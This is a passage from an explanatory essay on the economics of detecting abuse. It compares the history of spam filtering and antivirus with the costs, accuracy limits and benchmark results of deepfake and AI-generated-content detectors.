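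The arrangement works because large and small users need different products. A provider that handles millions of messages an hour wants the whole list on its own machines, which a public server can't easily provide. A small charity needs only occasional answers, which cost Spamhaus almost nothing. SURBL, which lists websites advertised in spam, divides its users similarly. Its *Usage Policy* offers free queries to organisations with fewer than 1,000 users or 250,000 messages a day, and says that revenue from the paid feed keeps the project going.

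Michelle Sullivan, an Australian, founded SORBS, another volunteer list, in 2001 to list open relays. By June 2009, SORBS had announced that it was for sale and would close the next month (Nichols, 2009, *Say it ain't so*). The software company GFI took it over, and it later passed to Proofpoint, which sells email security to companies. Proofpoint shut it down on 5 June 2024.

*Status of dnsbl.sorbs.net* quotes Proofpoint's explanation that it had considered factors "impacting the service's sustainability", but Proofpoint gave no figures. heise suspected economic reasons because Sullivan, by then a Proofpoint employee, was losing her job the same month. SORBS also had a history of blocking harmless addresses, and spammers attacked it constantly. Proofpoint had other products to sell and could do without SORBS, whereas Spamhaus depends on its paid data feed to stay in business.

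The cost of maintaining a shared defence such as a blocklist includes shutting it down safely. According to heise, spammers were trying to acquire the domain of the SORBS blocklist. Mail servers still configured to use SORBS after it closed would keep sending queries there, and a new owner could answer them however it liked.

### Companies pay by the employee

Companies were less willing to use free tools that their staff had to maintain. From the late 1990s they could instead buy a gateway, a filter that all incoming mail passes through before it reaches the company's own servers. Some gateways were programs that customers installed. Others were services, where customers routed their mail through the vendor's machines and paid a yearly fee per user.

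Three of the leading vendors sold out to larger companies within five years.

| Vendor | Buyer and date of agreement | Price | Users at the time | Price per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightmail | Symantec, May 2004 | about $370 million for 89% | over 300 million | about $1.40 |
| Postini | Google, July 2007 | $625 million | 10 million | about $63 |
| MessageLabs | Symantec, October 2008 | about $695 million | over 8 million | about $87 |

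Symantec already owned 11% of Brightmail, so the price implied a value of about $416 million for the whole company, and the $1.40 is based on that value. Brightmail had been about to go public but dropped the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Symantec to Acquire All of Anti-Spam Firm* (2004). The Postini price comes from eWeek's *Google to Buy Security Firm Postini for $625M* (2007), and the MessageLabs price comes from Virus Bulletin's *MessageLabs acquired by Symantec* (2008).

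The last column varies widely because the vendors had different customers. Brightmail had about 1,800 business customers, but it also filtered mail for large ISPs such as EarthLink and Verizon Online, as InformationWeek's *Symantec Buys Into Anti-Spam* notes. Those ISPs must account for most of its 300 million users. An ISP whose customers pay a flat monthly fee won't spend much on each mailbox. Postini and MessageLabs sold mainly to employers, who pay for the time staff spend sorting through spam. MessageLabs' revenue was about $145 million a year, or roughly $18 per user, and was growing by more than 20% a year.

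Google, by contrast, bought the Postini filter because it wanted companies to move their email and documents to Google Apps, its paid set of online office programs. Google's *Secure innovation* (2007) presented Postini as a way to make companies comfortable with the move. IT World Canada reported that in February 2008 Google cut the entry price for Postini's filtering from about $30 per user per year to $3. A version with more controls cost $12.

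Postini's founder, Scott Petry, who had stayed on at Google, explained the change in *Google Streamlines Security Apps*. "Before we would try and get more dollars for every feature," he said, whereas Google could now aim for a huge market. Some resellers who had earned their living from the higher price told eWeek that the cut was one more unfriendly move against them. An independent vendor would have found a 90% price cut very hard to match, but Google could accept little or no margin on the filter if it helped to sell the rest of the package.

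### Why the largest providers won

Free webmail took the same idea further by charging nothing for the filter. Rao and Reiley estimate that Yahoo spent about $55 million a year dealing with spam, or roughly $0.10 for each of its 500 million accounts. They compare this with an estimate of about $30 per user for firms in the United States, some 300 times as much.

The two figures measure slightly different things. Yahoo's is one company's internal cost, while a firm that buys a filter also pays for the vendor's sales staff and profit. Many Yahoo accounts were probably secondary or abandoned, whereas a firm counts employees who use their mail every day. Firms may also want stricter protection and someone on hand to recover lost messages. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If only one Yahoo account in ten had been active, the cost would have been $1.10 per active account,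 still less than 4% of $30.

The rest of the gap comes largely from fixed costs. A team of engineers that costs $10 million a year adds $10 per mailbox at a provider with one million mailboxes and $0.02 at a provider with 500 million. The team does much the same work at both because the spam is similar.

Large providers also get better information. Suppose one recipient in 10,000 reports a new spam message. If the spammer sends it to five million accounts at one provider, that provider soon has 500 reports and can block the remaining copies. A company with 200 employees will most likely get no reports. Better filtering attracts more users, who send in more reports. Reports can be wrong or malicious, as Graham warned when proposing a shared collection of spam, but a provider with many honest reports can more easily discount the false ones.

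The market became more concentrated over this period. Rao and Reiley report that the three largest webmail services went from 55% of the market to nearly 85% in six years. Filtering was only one reason. The big services also offered far more storage than most ISPs, and an address that people could keep when they moved house. A small provider could add storage fairly easily, but it had no way to get spam reports from several hundred million users.

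In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham had hoped instead that each user would have a personal filter, trained on their own mail, so that a spammer who got past one would still face millions of others. He thought the filters should be as varied as possible. Because three services dominate, a spammer can open a free account at each and test messages there before sending them. The providers accepted this weakness in exchange for faster and more plentiful reports, and the Yahoo figures suggest that this saved a lot of money.

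Graham also predicted that spammers would stop once good filters made spam unprofitable, but they have not stopped. Converge Digest reported that 62% of the 91 billion messages Brightmail processed in February 2004 were spam. Kaspersky (2026) found that spam made up 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025. Brightmail and Kaspersky see different mail, so the real drop may be smaller or larger, and neither figure measures how much spam reaches an inbox. Filtering became a permanent running cost, and it has kept its funding because mail providers can't offer a usable mailbox without it.

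### What a platform would lose without a detector

Mail providers paid for spam filtering because they would otherwise have lost customers. Users see spam at once, find it annoying and can open an account elsewhere in a few minutes. Blocking spam also immediately saves the provider storage and computing time. Video-meeting services have a similar motive to detect synthetic media, since companies might leave if impostors with cloned faces kept joining their calls. Social media companies have much less motive, since few viewers leave over a fake they enjoyed.

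Free labels are also harder to get for deepfakes than for spam. Graham started by observing that recipients recognise spam easily, and everything that followed, including the report button and the retraining, depended on their ability to do so. Ordinary viewers often can't recognise a good deepfake. If a platform added a button for reporting fakes, many people would report genuine videos of politicians they disliked, and few would report a convincing fake. The platform would have to pay experts for reliable labels or get known fakes directly from the generators.

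A platform would also get much less help from a first stage like Yahoo's. Spam comes in bulk from servers that many providers have seen before, so the server's address is often enough to identify it. A deepfake may be a single upload from an ordinary person's account with years of harmless pictures. Platforms can watch new or suspicious accounts more closely, which should work against people who post fakes in bulk. For other fakes, they would have to analyse the content, which takes far more computing for a video than for an email.

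The history of email suggests that a few large companies will do most of the detecting, and do it cheaply, if their motive is strong enough, but this harms other people in less visible ways. When three services hold 85% of the mailboxes, a charity whose newsletter they wrongly classify as spam loses most of its readers, and it has little bargaining power because it isn't their customer. Someone whose genuine video a dominant platform labels as fake would be in the same position. Small sites and newsrooms would need to buy detection, probably from independent companies that the same large platforms would want to acquire. When Google acquired Postini, Postini's customers got a much lower price, but the filter they depended on now belonged to a company that also wanted to run their email.

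## When a detector repays the party that buys it

Yahoo spent about $55 million a year on spam because users would have abandoned a mailbox without a filter. A bank or platform that is thinking of buying a detector of synthetic media can work out whether it would pay in a similar way. Its net benefit over a year is

*N*[*p*·*t*·*L* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*c* − *k*] − *F*.

The table explains the terms and gives invented values for two buyers, a bank that screens phone calls for cloned voices and a social media platform that scans uploaded videos.

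| Term | Meaning | Bank | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | Items checked in a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| *p* | Base rate of fakes | 0.01% | 1% |
| *t* | True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| *f* | False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| *L* | Loss the buyer avoids per fake caught | $10,000 | $0.10 |
| *c* | Cost of one false alarm | $5 | $1 |
| *k* | Cost of one check | $0.05 | $0.005 |
| *F* | Yearly upkeep | left open | left open |

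The terms inside the brackets are the average saving per item, the average cost of false alarms per item and the price of a check. Upkeep is outside the brackets because retraining and testing cost about the same no matter how many items the buyer checks. *t* and *f* are fixed in the formula, although both usually get worse as generators change.

*L* is the hardest term to estimate. It covers only losses that the buyer would have borne and that the alarm prevents. If the bank would have recovered half the money anyway, or if the customer would have borne the loss, *L* is smaller than the sum the fraudster tried to steal. For payments by companies, *L* may be well above $10,000. In *Plus Ça Change*, a talk at Cambridge, Clayton (2019) quoted FBI figures on business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to redirect a payment. In 2018 the FBI received 20,373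 complaints, with losses totaling $1.298 billion, or about $64,000 per complaint. Companies that lose little probably complain less often, so the true average may be lower.

### A bank that screens its calls

Of the bank's million calls, 100 are fake. The detector catches 90 of them, which saves $900,000. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 genuine calls, and these 9,999 false alarms cost about $50,000. The checks cost another $50,000. The bank therefore gains about $800,000 before upkeep.

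Yet only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, fewer than 1%, are correct. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that the same problem limits programs that watch computer networks for break-ins. Staff who see a hundred false alarms for each real one may start ignoring alarms, and the bank would then miss fakes that the software flagged. The bank in the example still gains overall because a correct alarm is worth 2,000 times what a false one costs.

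Acting on every alarm is expensive, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores its alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a middle course called waiting-time policies. A bank could, for instance, wait to act until a second, independent check with the same error rates agreed with the first. About 45% of the alarms it acted on would then be correct, and it would save about $49,500 on false alarms. But nine more fakes would get through, at a cost of $90,000, so with these numbers the bank should act on every alarm. Waiting would save money only if a false alarm cost more than about $9.

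In general, if an item has a probability *q* of being fake, acting on it gains *q*·*L* and costs (1 − *q*)·*c* on average, so acting is worthwhile whenever *q* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *L*). For the bank, this threshold is 5/10,005, or about 0.05%, so it should question a caller even if the chance of fraud is only one in 2,000.

The bank's gain also depends on how common fakes are. It breaks even at about 11 fakes per million calls before upkeep, or about 67 if upkeep costs $500,000 a year. A bank with a tenth as many calls would gain only about $80,000 before upkeep, so it would probably have to buy from a vendor that spreads the upkeep over many customers.

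These figures leave out the cost to honest callers. If each false alarm also costs the caller $100, perhaps because a payment arrives late, callers lose about $1 million in total. The detector then does about $200,000 more harm than good, even before upkeep, but the bank would still gain by buying it.

### A platform that scans its uploads

Fakes are a hundred times more common among the platform's uploads than among the bank's calls. The uploads include 10,000 fakes, and the detector catches 9,000. Suppose each fake does $20 of harm to society, of which only $0.10 falls on the platform.

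| | Society | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Value of catching 9,000 fakes | $180,000 | $900 |
| Cost of 9,900 false alarms | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Cost of a million checks | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Result before upkeep | $165,100 gain | $14,000 loss |
| Result with a perfect detector | $195,000 gain | $4,000 loss |

Better accuracy can't close this gap. Even a detector that caught every fake and never raised a false alarm would save the platform only $1,000, and the checks would still cost $5,000. In general, however accurate the detector, the buyer's result can't exceed *N*(*p*·*L* − *k*) − *F*. This is negative whenever a check costs more than *p*·*L*, the average loss per upload. Here the average loss is a tenth of a cent and a check costs half a cent. If a research grant produces a more accurate detector, this platform will therefore still have no financial reason to use it.

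The platform would break even, before upkeep, if *L*, the amount it saves by catching each fake, rose to $1.66, about 8% of the harm to society. Fines, lawsuits or the loss of advertisers could raise *L*.

Checking fewer uploads can also help. Suppose the platform checks only the 10,000 uploads that are most suspicious or most widely viewed, and that these include half of the fakes. The platform then gains $350 before upkeep, and society gains about $90,000. The platform no longer loses money on each check, but $350 pays for hardly any upkeep. The benefit to society could also be larger or smaller, because $20 is an average. Many fakes do no harm, while one sexual deepfake can do more harm than thousands of others.

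The gap between private and social benefit also affects how a platform uses a detector it already owns. By the rule above, society would gain from action against any upload with more than a 4.8% chance of being fake (1/21). The platform gains only if the chance is above 91% (1/1.10). It would therefore set a much higher threshold than is best for society and let many fakes through. Outsiders might blame the software, although it would have caught more fakes with a lower threshold.

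### What spammers earned and what others paid

Detection can cost far more than attackers earn, and spam is the best-documented example. *The Economics of Spam*, by Rao and Reiley, estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertise collect about $200 million a year worldwide. Spam therefore costs other people about $100 for every dollar of this revenue, and the ratio would be higher if the cost estimate were also worldwide.

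Most of the $20 billion is users' lost time. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), put that time at $14 billion and technology at $6.5 billion, which adds up to slightly more than the published total. Rao and Reiley had assumed that each message that gets past the filters takes five seconds to deal with, at an average wage of $25 an hour. Gans asked around and found that one second was more realistic, which would cut the $14 billion to $2.8 billion. The total cost would then be a little under 50 times what spammers and their merchants collect, and the cost of technology alone is about 30 times that amount.

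Some of the evidence on spammers' income comes from a 2008 experiment in which computer scientists took over a small part of Storm, a botnet that advertised an online pharmacy. They changed the links in messages that the infected computers were going to send anyway, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the pharmacy's website. The copy recorded what visitors put in their baskets and showed an error message when they tried to check out.

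Over 26 days the computers sent about 350 million messages. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them, about 10,500 visits to the site followed, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. Their orders totaled $2,732, with one sale for every 12 million messages. Hiring someone to send the messages would have cost over $25,000 at the market price, so the researchers suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. The researchers controlled only about 1.5% of the botnet, and estimated that all of it could bring in $3.5 million a year. An estimate based on 28 sales is very uncertain, but it suggests that spammers worked on thin margins and that slightly better filters might have put some out of business. A fraudster who takes $10,000 from one victim with a cloned voice can stay profitable with many more failures per success than a spammer who sells $100 of pills.

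Anderson and colleagues gave an even more lopsided example. A single botnet sent about a third of all spam in 2010 and earned its owners roughly $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over a billion dollars on preventing spam. These two figures are not closely comparable. According to Krebs on Security (2012), which reported the $2.7 million, a spammer using the name GeRa and associates earned that sum over three years from a single pharmacy programme. The billion is a yearly figure for defence against all spammers, and the only market figure that Anderson and colleagues cite for it is a 2005 estimate of $1.31 billion for content filtering.

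GeRa was also only one of many advertisers working for unlicensed online pharmacies. Anderson and colleagues estimated these pharmacies' worldwide revenue at up to $288 million in 2010, including sales that came through search engines. Advertisers typically received 35% to 40% of the revenue. The $1.31 billion is less than five times the full $288 million, but several hundred times GeRa's earnings.

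Even with an exact ratio, a buyer couldn't tell whether the defence was worth its cost, because that depends on how much harm it prevents, and criminals may earn very little from crimes that do great harm. Anderson and colleagues cite British government figures for robbery, which put the robber's takings at £109 on average and the victim's distress at £3,048. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate may earn nothing.

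### Products or policing

Anderson and colleagues define the cost of a crime to society as the sum of victims' direct losses, indirect losses such as reduced trust in online banking, and the cost of defence. A company has reason to invest in protection if doing so reduces its own direct losses. A government can also count indirect losses, and should keep spending on shared defences such as policing as long as each extra dollar prevents at least a dollar of loss.

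For older crimes, victims' losses are much larger than the cost of defence. In Canada in 2003, victims lost $47 billion to crime, while the justice system cost $13 billion and defence cost $10 billion. The new kinds of cybercrime reverse this pattern. Anderson and colleagues estimated that these crimes earned criminals perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen a year, while indirect and defence costs were at least ten times as high, so they advised moving money from security products to policing.

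Arresting a gang lowers *p* for every possible victim, whereas a detector protects only its buyer and perhaps the buyer's customers. No single bank has much reason to pay for the arrest, because most of the benefit goes to others. Arrests would even hurt sellers of detectors. If the police halved the number of fake calls, the bank's gain from its detector would fall from about $800,000 to $350,000. Gans made a similar point about spam, comparing security firms to arms dealers who would not want a permanent solution.

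Seven years later, most of the same researchers repeated the study. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) reports that about half of all property crime had moved online but the overall picture was the same. The new computer crimes cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against the botnets and other infrastructure behind cybercrime cost tens of dollars. The researchers repeated their earlier advice, and in *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a post on their blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they wrote that most cyber-criminals "operate with impunity".

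Clayton, who worked on both studies, said in the 2019 talk that police budgets had not changed since 2012. The advice therefore remained largely untested. The studies compare total spending with total losses, so they don't show how much crime another million dollars of policing would prevent. Criminals who live abroad are also difficult to arrest, and Anderson and colleagues complained that Russia had not cooperated enough for the police to arrest spammers there.

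The case for policing is stronger for voice-cloning fraud than for sexual deepfakes. A gang that clones voices to defraud hundreds of people resembles the spammers of 2010, and one successful investigation could spare many victims. Sexual deepfakes often come from unconnected people, so each arrest prevents much less.

Clayton also predicted that in the short term "deep fakes and AI will sound very scary", but that the big money would stay in tax, welfare and VAT fraud. Deepfakes have multiplied since then, but fear can still lead a buyer to overestimate *p* or *L* and buy a detector that isn't worth its price.

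### What the spending on spam bought

Comparing the cost of defence with the remaining losses has an obvious weakness, because the defence is partly why the losses are small. Terry Zink, who worked in the security industry, raised this after hearing a talk on the study by Anderson and colleagues in 2012. Zink drew a comparison with dental care, which took about $50 a year for toothpaste and similar products and a few hundred dollars for the dentist. Zink guessed that without the toothpaste the dentist would cost several thousand, and wrote that nobody knew what cybercrime would cost if people stopped paying to prevent it.

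Rao and Reiley estimated that without investment in spam filtering, users would receive 100 times as much spam and the total loss would exceed $1 trillion. They warned against taking this number literally, since most people would give up email long before losses got that high. Gans concluded that $8 billion to $20 billion a year "appears to be the price of having email". On this view, the spending bought a usable way to communicate, which is worth far more than the time filters save.

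This is a good argument for having spam filters, but it doesn't show that every dollar spent on them was worthwhile. For example, suppose the bank adds a second, independent detector with the same accuracy and price to check every call the first one passed. Only ten fakes are left, and the second detector catches nine of them. This saves $90,000, but the checks and false alarms cost about $99,000, so the second detector loses money. The two detectors together still gain the bank about $791,000 before upkeep. Anderson and colleagues could therefore be right that society spends too much on security products, even if email would have collapsed without spam filters.

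The value of a defence also depends on the alternatives. Gans pointed out that the billions pay for email that lets strangers write to anyone, and wondered whether a closed circle of known contacts might be better. A bank could likewise stop trusting incoming calls. With the detector, it pays about $100,000 for checks and false alarms and loses another $100,000 to the ten fakes that get through. If only 50,000 of its million calls ask for a payment, and calling the customer back on a known number costs $2, the bank could confirm every payment for $100,000. If these callbacks stopped all the fraud, they would cost half as much as relying on the detector, not counting the detector's upkeep.

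## Why detection falls behind, and where it catches up

The bank in the last section had a detector that caught 90% of fake calls all year. Real detectors become less accurate over time, because attackers change their material while the detector still looks for what they used before. How much money a detector needs after its first version depends on how fast its accuracy falls and how much of the loss retraining recovers.

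### Why defenders are usually late

Attackers move second, because a detector protects nobody until it is in use, and by then they can test their material against it. The computer scientist Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, pointed out that an attacker who knows a monitoring program's alarm threshold can write a virus that stays below it.

Repeated tries greatly help the attacker. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the versions of a fake that an attacker might make, and the attacker can check each version before using it. If the versions pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The victim sees only the version that passed, so a test that allows only one try per fake overstates how well the detector will do against such an attacker. Developers can restrict who uses a detector and how often, but this also keeps it from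 newsrooms that need it. Leibowicz and colleagues described this problem as the detection dilemma.

New generators also change the data. A detector learns from the fakes that existed when its developers built it, and a new generator may leave different traces. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested an image detector made by their company, BitMind, on pictures from 21 generators. Its AUROC was at least 99.9% for 18 of them but only 85.6% for one called Hourglass, which builds its images differently from most of the others. New malware families cause the same problem for antivirus software.

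Finally, defenders usually get their training examples after an attack has begun. Symantec's programmers could not write a signature for a virus until they had a copy of it. With deepfakes, someone must also establish that the item is fake. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set built from suspicious media that circulated in 2024. Seven people labelled the items by looking for the original sources, comparing clips with full-length recordings and searching for signs of AI such as impossible anatomy. The team's leader checked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% of those for videos, 7.9% for audio and 9% for images, mostly over whether there was enough evidence for a verdict.

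Defenders can avoid this work by running a new generator themselves, since they then know everything it produces is fake. But they have to wait for access to it, and criminals may have had it for weeks by then.

### Cohen's proof, and why antivirus software worked anyway

Cohen also proved that no program can tell every virus from every harmless program. Suppose someone had written a perfect detector. An attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself, infects other files if the result is "harmless," and does nothing harmful if the result is "virus." The detector would be wrong either way. Improving the detector doesn't help, because the attacker can build the improved version into the program too.

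David Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same result from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly for all programs. If we take any program, remove its ability to change files, and add a final step that infects a file, the new program behaves like a virus only if the original finishes and the final step runs. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

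As Evans explains, the proof shows that every detector must be wrong about some programs, but a detector can still be right about nearly all the programs people encounter. Antivirus vendors choose how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer viruses. Cohen had suggested the same compromise in 1984.

Cohen also wrote that "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme", and that any particular scheme can be beaten by a particular virus. These two claims describe the subscription business fairly well, since customers needed protection only from viruses in circulation, not from every one that could be written.

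Defenders can also make a suspicious program harmless without deciding whether it is malicious. Evans describes running it on copies of the user's files and discarding the copies afterwards. Nothing comparable exists for a fake video. A platform can add a warning label, but the viewer still sees the video.

### When fakes and genuine items overlap

Cohen's proof depends on a contrived program and sets no limit on how often a detector is right about ordinary ones. A later theorem does limit average performance. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for every detector

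AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

TV, or total variation distance, measures how much generated and genuine content differ. It is the largest difference in how often any trait occurs in the two, where a trait can be any combination of features, however subtle. TV is 0 if a generator produces exactly the same mix of content as people do, and 1 if the two never overlap. Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about text, but the theorem also applies to images, audio and video.

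For example, suppose 20% of generated texts have a trait that no human text has, and 20% of human texts have a trait that no generated text has. The remaining 80% of each are indistinguishable. TV is then 0.2. If we pick one generated and one human text at random, at least one of them has a telltale trait in 36% of cases, and a good detector ranks those pairs correctly. In the other 64% it can only guess, and it is right half the time. Its AUROC is therefore 36% + 32% = 68%, which is exactly the limit that the formula gives:

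0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2²/2 = 0.68.

No detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Averaging the highest possible true positive rate over all false positive rates gives the formula's bound on AUROC, but the simpler limit is often more useful to a buyer.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 11% |
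| 0.2 | 68% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 51% |
| 0.89 | 99.4% | 90% |

A detector like the bank's, which caught 90% of fakes with a false positive rate of 1%, is possible only if the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and cloned voices is at least 0.89. The two would have to differ in nearly every call. Engler's prediction that deepfakes will become "literally perfect" corresponds to a TV of 0, at which no detector can do better than guessing.

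The theorem is certain, but nobody knows what TV is for current generators. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and acknowledge that it is extremely hard to estimate from a limited number of texts. To test the assumption, they trained small neural networks on an artificial language simple enough for them to calculate TV exactly, and estimated TV for several sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In both tests, larger models had a lower TV. This supports the assumption but doesn't show how low TV is now or how low it will go.

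A fake that convinces people can still have a high TV, since TV counts every difference software could detect, including those nobody can see or hear. A generator's maker can also raise TV by adding a watermark.

### More samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but consider it too pessimistic when a defender has many items from the same source. Their example is a suspected bot account on social media, whose posts the defender can collect and judge together.

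In the example above, a generated text had no telltale trait 80% of the time. If an account has ten independent posts, the chance that none has such a trait is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Because more posts give the defender more evidence, the highest possible AUROC rises from 68% for one post to 95% for five and 99.4% for ten, even though the generator is as good as before.

This example is favourable because one post can settle the matter. Often each post only shifts the odds slightly, and more of them are necessary. Chakraborty and colleagues show that to reach an AUROC of *A*, the number of samples has to be on the order of

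log(1/(1 − *A*)) / TV².

Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of samples needed, while raising the target from 90% to 99% only doubles it. As long as TV is above 0, enough samples will bring the best possible detector as close to perfect as anyone wants. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), notes that longer texts also help.

The argument requires all the samples to come from one source and to be largely independent. An account that mixes its owner's posts with generated ones breaks the first condition. The frames of a short video break the second, since each frame is almost the same as the one before. Often there is only one item to judge, such as a student's essay or a supposed secret recording of a politician released just before an election.

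Bot networks and fraud gangs that call hundreds of people with the same tools produce many samples. A bank that stores suspicious calls, or several banks that compare them, could detect a gang even if no single call were conclusive. Collecting and linking calls also costs money, but a new generator doesn't make that work obsolete.

### What an attacker can't leave out

Graham thought that filters would beat spam because spammers "have to deliver their message". To get past a filter trained on someone's own mail, spam would have to look like that person's ordinary mail, most of which is not a sales pitch. Graham expected the surviving spam to shrink to a line or two asking the reader to look at a website, which sells less than an exciting message. Graham estimated that spam drew at most 15 responses per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. Spammers therefore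 had few customers to lose, and each step they took to avoid the filter made their spam less profitable.

Malware is under a similar constraint, because the attacker can't remove actions such as encrypting files or sending out passwords without giving up the purpose of the attack. A security program can therefore watch for these actions, even if it has never seen the malware before. This produces false alarms, because some harmless programs also encrypt files.

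A fake image only has to convince the people who see it. They may never notice the traces that a detector looks for, so its maker may lose nothing by removing them. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. In its test, volunteers watched short silent videos, including some that the generator LTX 2.3 had made from a single photograph-like frame. They called 25.2% of these generated videos fake and 24.0% of the genuine ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Yet three detectors had AUROCs of 80% to 84% on the same kind of video. The detectors were using differences that people don't see, and a later version of the generator could eliminate those differences without changing how its videos look to viewers.

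The opposite also occurred with another generator, Grok Imagine 1.0. Volunteers recognised 76.5% of its videos as fake, while eight of the nine detectors tested had AUROCs below 50%, meaning they tended to rate genuine videos as more likely to be fake than generated ones. An image's ability to convince people is largely separate from its ability to get past software, whereas for spam the two are closely linked.

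Fraud is closer to spam than to propaganda, because a caller with a cloned voice must still ask for something. If the caller asks for a payment, the bank can check whether the customer has paid that account before and whether the sum is unusual. The bank doesn't need to know whether the voice was synthetic, and the same checks stop impostors who use their own voices. Honest customers also make urgent payments to new accounts, so these signals produce false alarms. But the signals don't disappear when voice generators improve.

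A fabricated speech by a politician contains no request to the viewer, and neither does a sexual deepfake, unless its maker uses it for extortion. A fact-checker may be able to find the original recording of the speech or show that the politician was elsewhere, but this takes hours, and the result applies to one video. A detector that judges the content of these fakes can use only the traces in the media, which change with the generator. Whoever pays for detecting them should therefore expect to spend more on upkeep than a bank does, although, as the platform example showed, they usually have less to gain.

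### Early tests: 2020 and 2024

Facebook, now Meta, worked with Microsoft and several universities to organise the first large public test of deepfake detectors. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) describes the design. Entrants trained their detectors on 115,000 videos made for the purpose with paid actors, and competed for $1 million in prizes. A public leaderboard showed their progress. The organisers then ran the detectors on 10,000 videos entrants had never seen, including real deepfakes from the internet.

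The best result on the public data was 82.56%. On the unseen videos, the winner among the 2,114 participants reached 65.18%. The winner had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had ranked 37th. Meta called these figures accuracy, but Meta's (2020) web page for the dataset calls them average precision, a different measure. Whichever measure is meant, results on the public data were a poor guide to results on unseen videos.

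Many detectors were also far too confident. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that 60% of submissions did as well as or better than a program that gave every video a 50% chance of being fake, so about 40% did worse. The scoring method punished confident mistakes heavily, so some of these detectors may still have ranked fakes above genuine videos fairly well. But a user who took their probabilities at face value would have been better off without them.

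Deepfake-Eval-2024 uses media that people had come across, rather than videos made for a test. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages, from 88 websites. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit media-checking service for journalists and later for the public. Chandra and colleagues ran nine publicly available detectors on it. The detectors had AUROCs of 43% to 63%, compared with 87% to 100% on the data in their original publications.

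Further training on 60% of the new data greatly improved some detectors. On the remaining 40%, the best video detector's accuracy rose from 63% to 82% and the best audio detector's from 58% to 92%. Two of the three image detectors hardly improved, probably because 1,975 images were too few to learn from. For video and audio, the best commercial detectors were only slightly more accurate than the best retrained public ones, so Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' advantage may come mainly from better training data.

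People tended to send TrueMedia.org items that they could not judge themselves, so the set is harder than a typical day's uploads. But the audio results may be too favourable, because the labellers relied partly on commercial detectors when they found no original source. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found a similar gap with a different design. Pirogov and Artemev, who work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, made more than 500,000 face-swapped images with two popular tools. Fewer than half of the six public detectors they tested had an AUROC above 60%, and ordinary image processing lowered the scores further.

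### DF26 and the newest generators

Shykula and colleagues published DF26 in September 2026. It contains 2,691 five-second videos of one person speaking. Of these, 271 are genuine and 2,420 come from seven recent generators. To stop detectors from relying on differences in subject, the researchers had an AI model describe each genuine video and gave the description to the generators. They also removed the sound and rejected videos with captions or logos.

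They then tested nine academic detectors published in 2025 and 2026, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of otherwise genuine videos with swapped or altered faces. The detectors' AUROCs were 76% to 94% on Celeb-DF++, a newer set of face manipulations, but only 44% to 70% on DF26. The detector that did best on Celeb-DF++, with 94.3%, fell to 49.8% on DF26, which is no better than guessing.

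DF26 shows that a recent design can't make up for old training data. In FaceForensics++ the fake part of the picture is a face, whereas the new generators create the whole scene, so the detectors were trained to find a kind of trace that may not have been there. DF26 did not test commercial detectors, so it doesn't show whether they fail in the same way.

Another experiment separated the effect of the training data's age from the difficulty of the task. The researchers retrained the best-performing design on a few dozen pairs of genuine and generated videos, using one open generator at a time, then tested each version on other videos from all seven generators. The table gives the AUROC for three commercial generators and the average over all the tests.

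| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Kling 3.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (2019) | 66.5% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 95.6% | 69.9% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 80.5% | 50.6% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 73.0% | 65.5% | 72.3% |

Training on HunyuanVideo made the detector very good at recognising videos from two commercial generators it had never seen. Those videos evidently still contain traces that software can find, so TV was not close to 0 for them. But nothing helped with Kling, and training on LTX made the average worse. Newer data is not enough by itself; developers need data from many generators and can't be sure in advance which will be useful.

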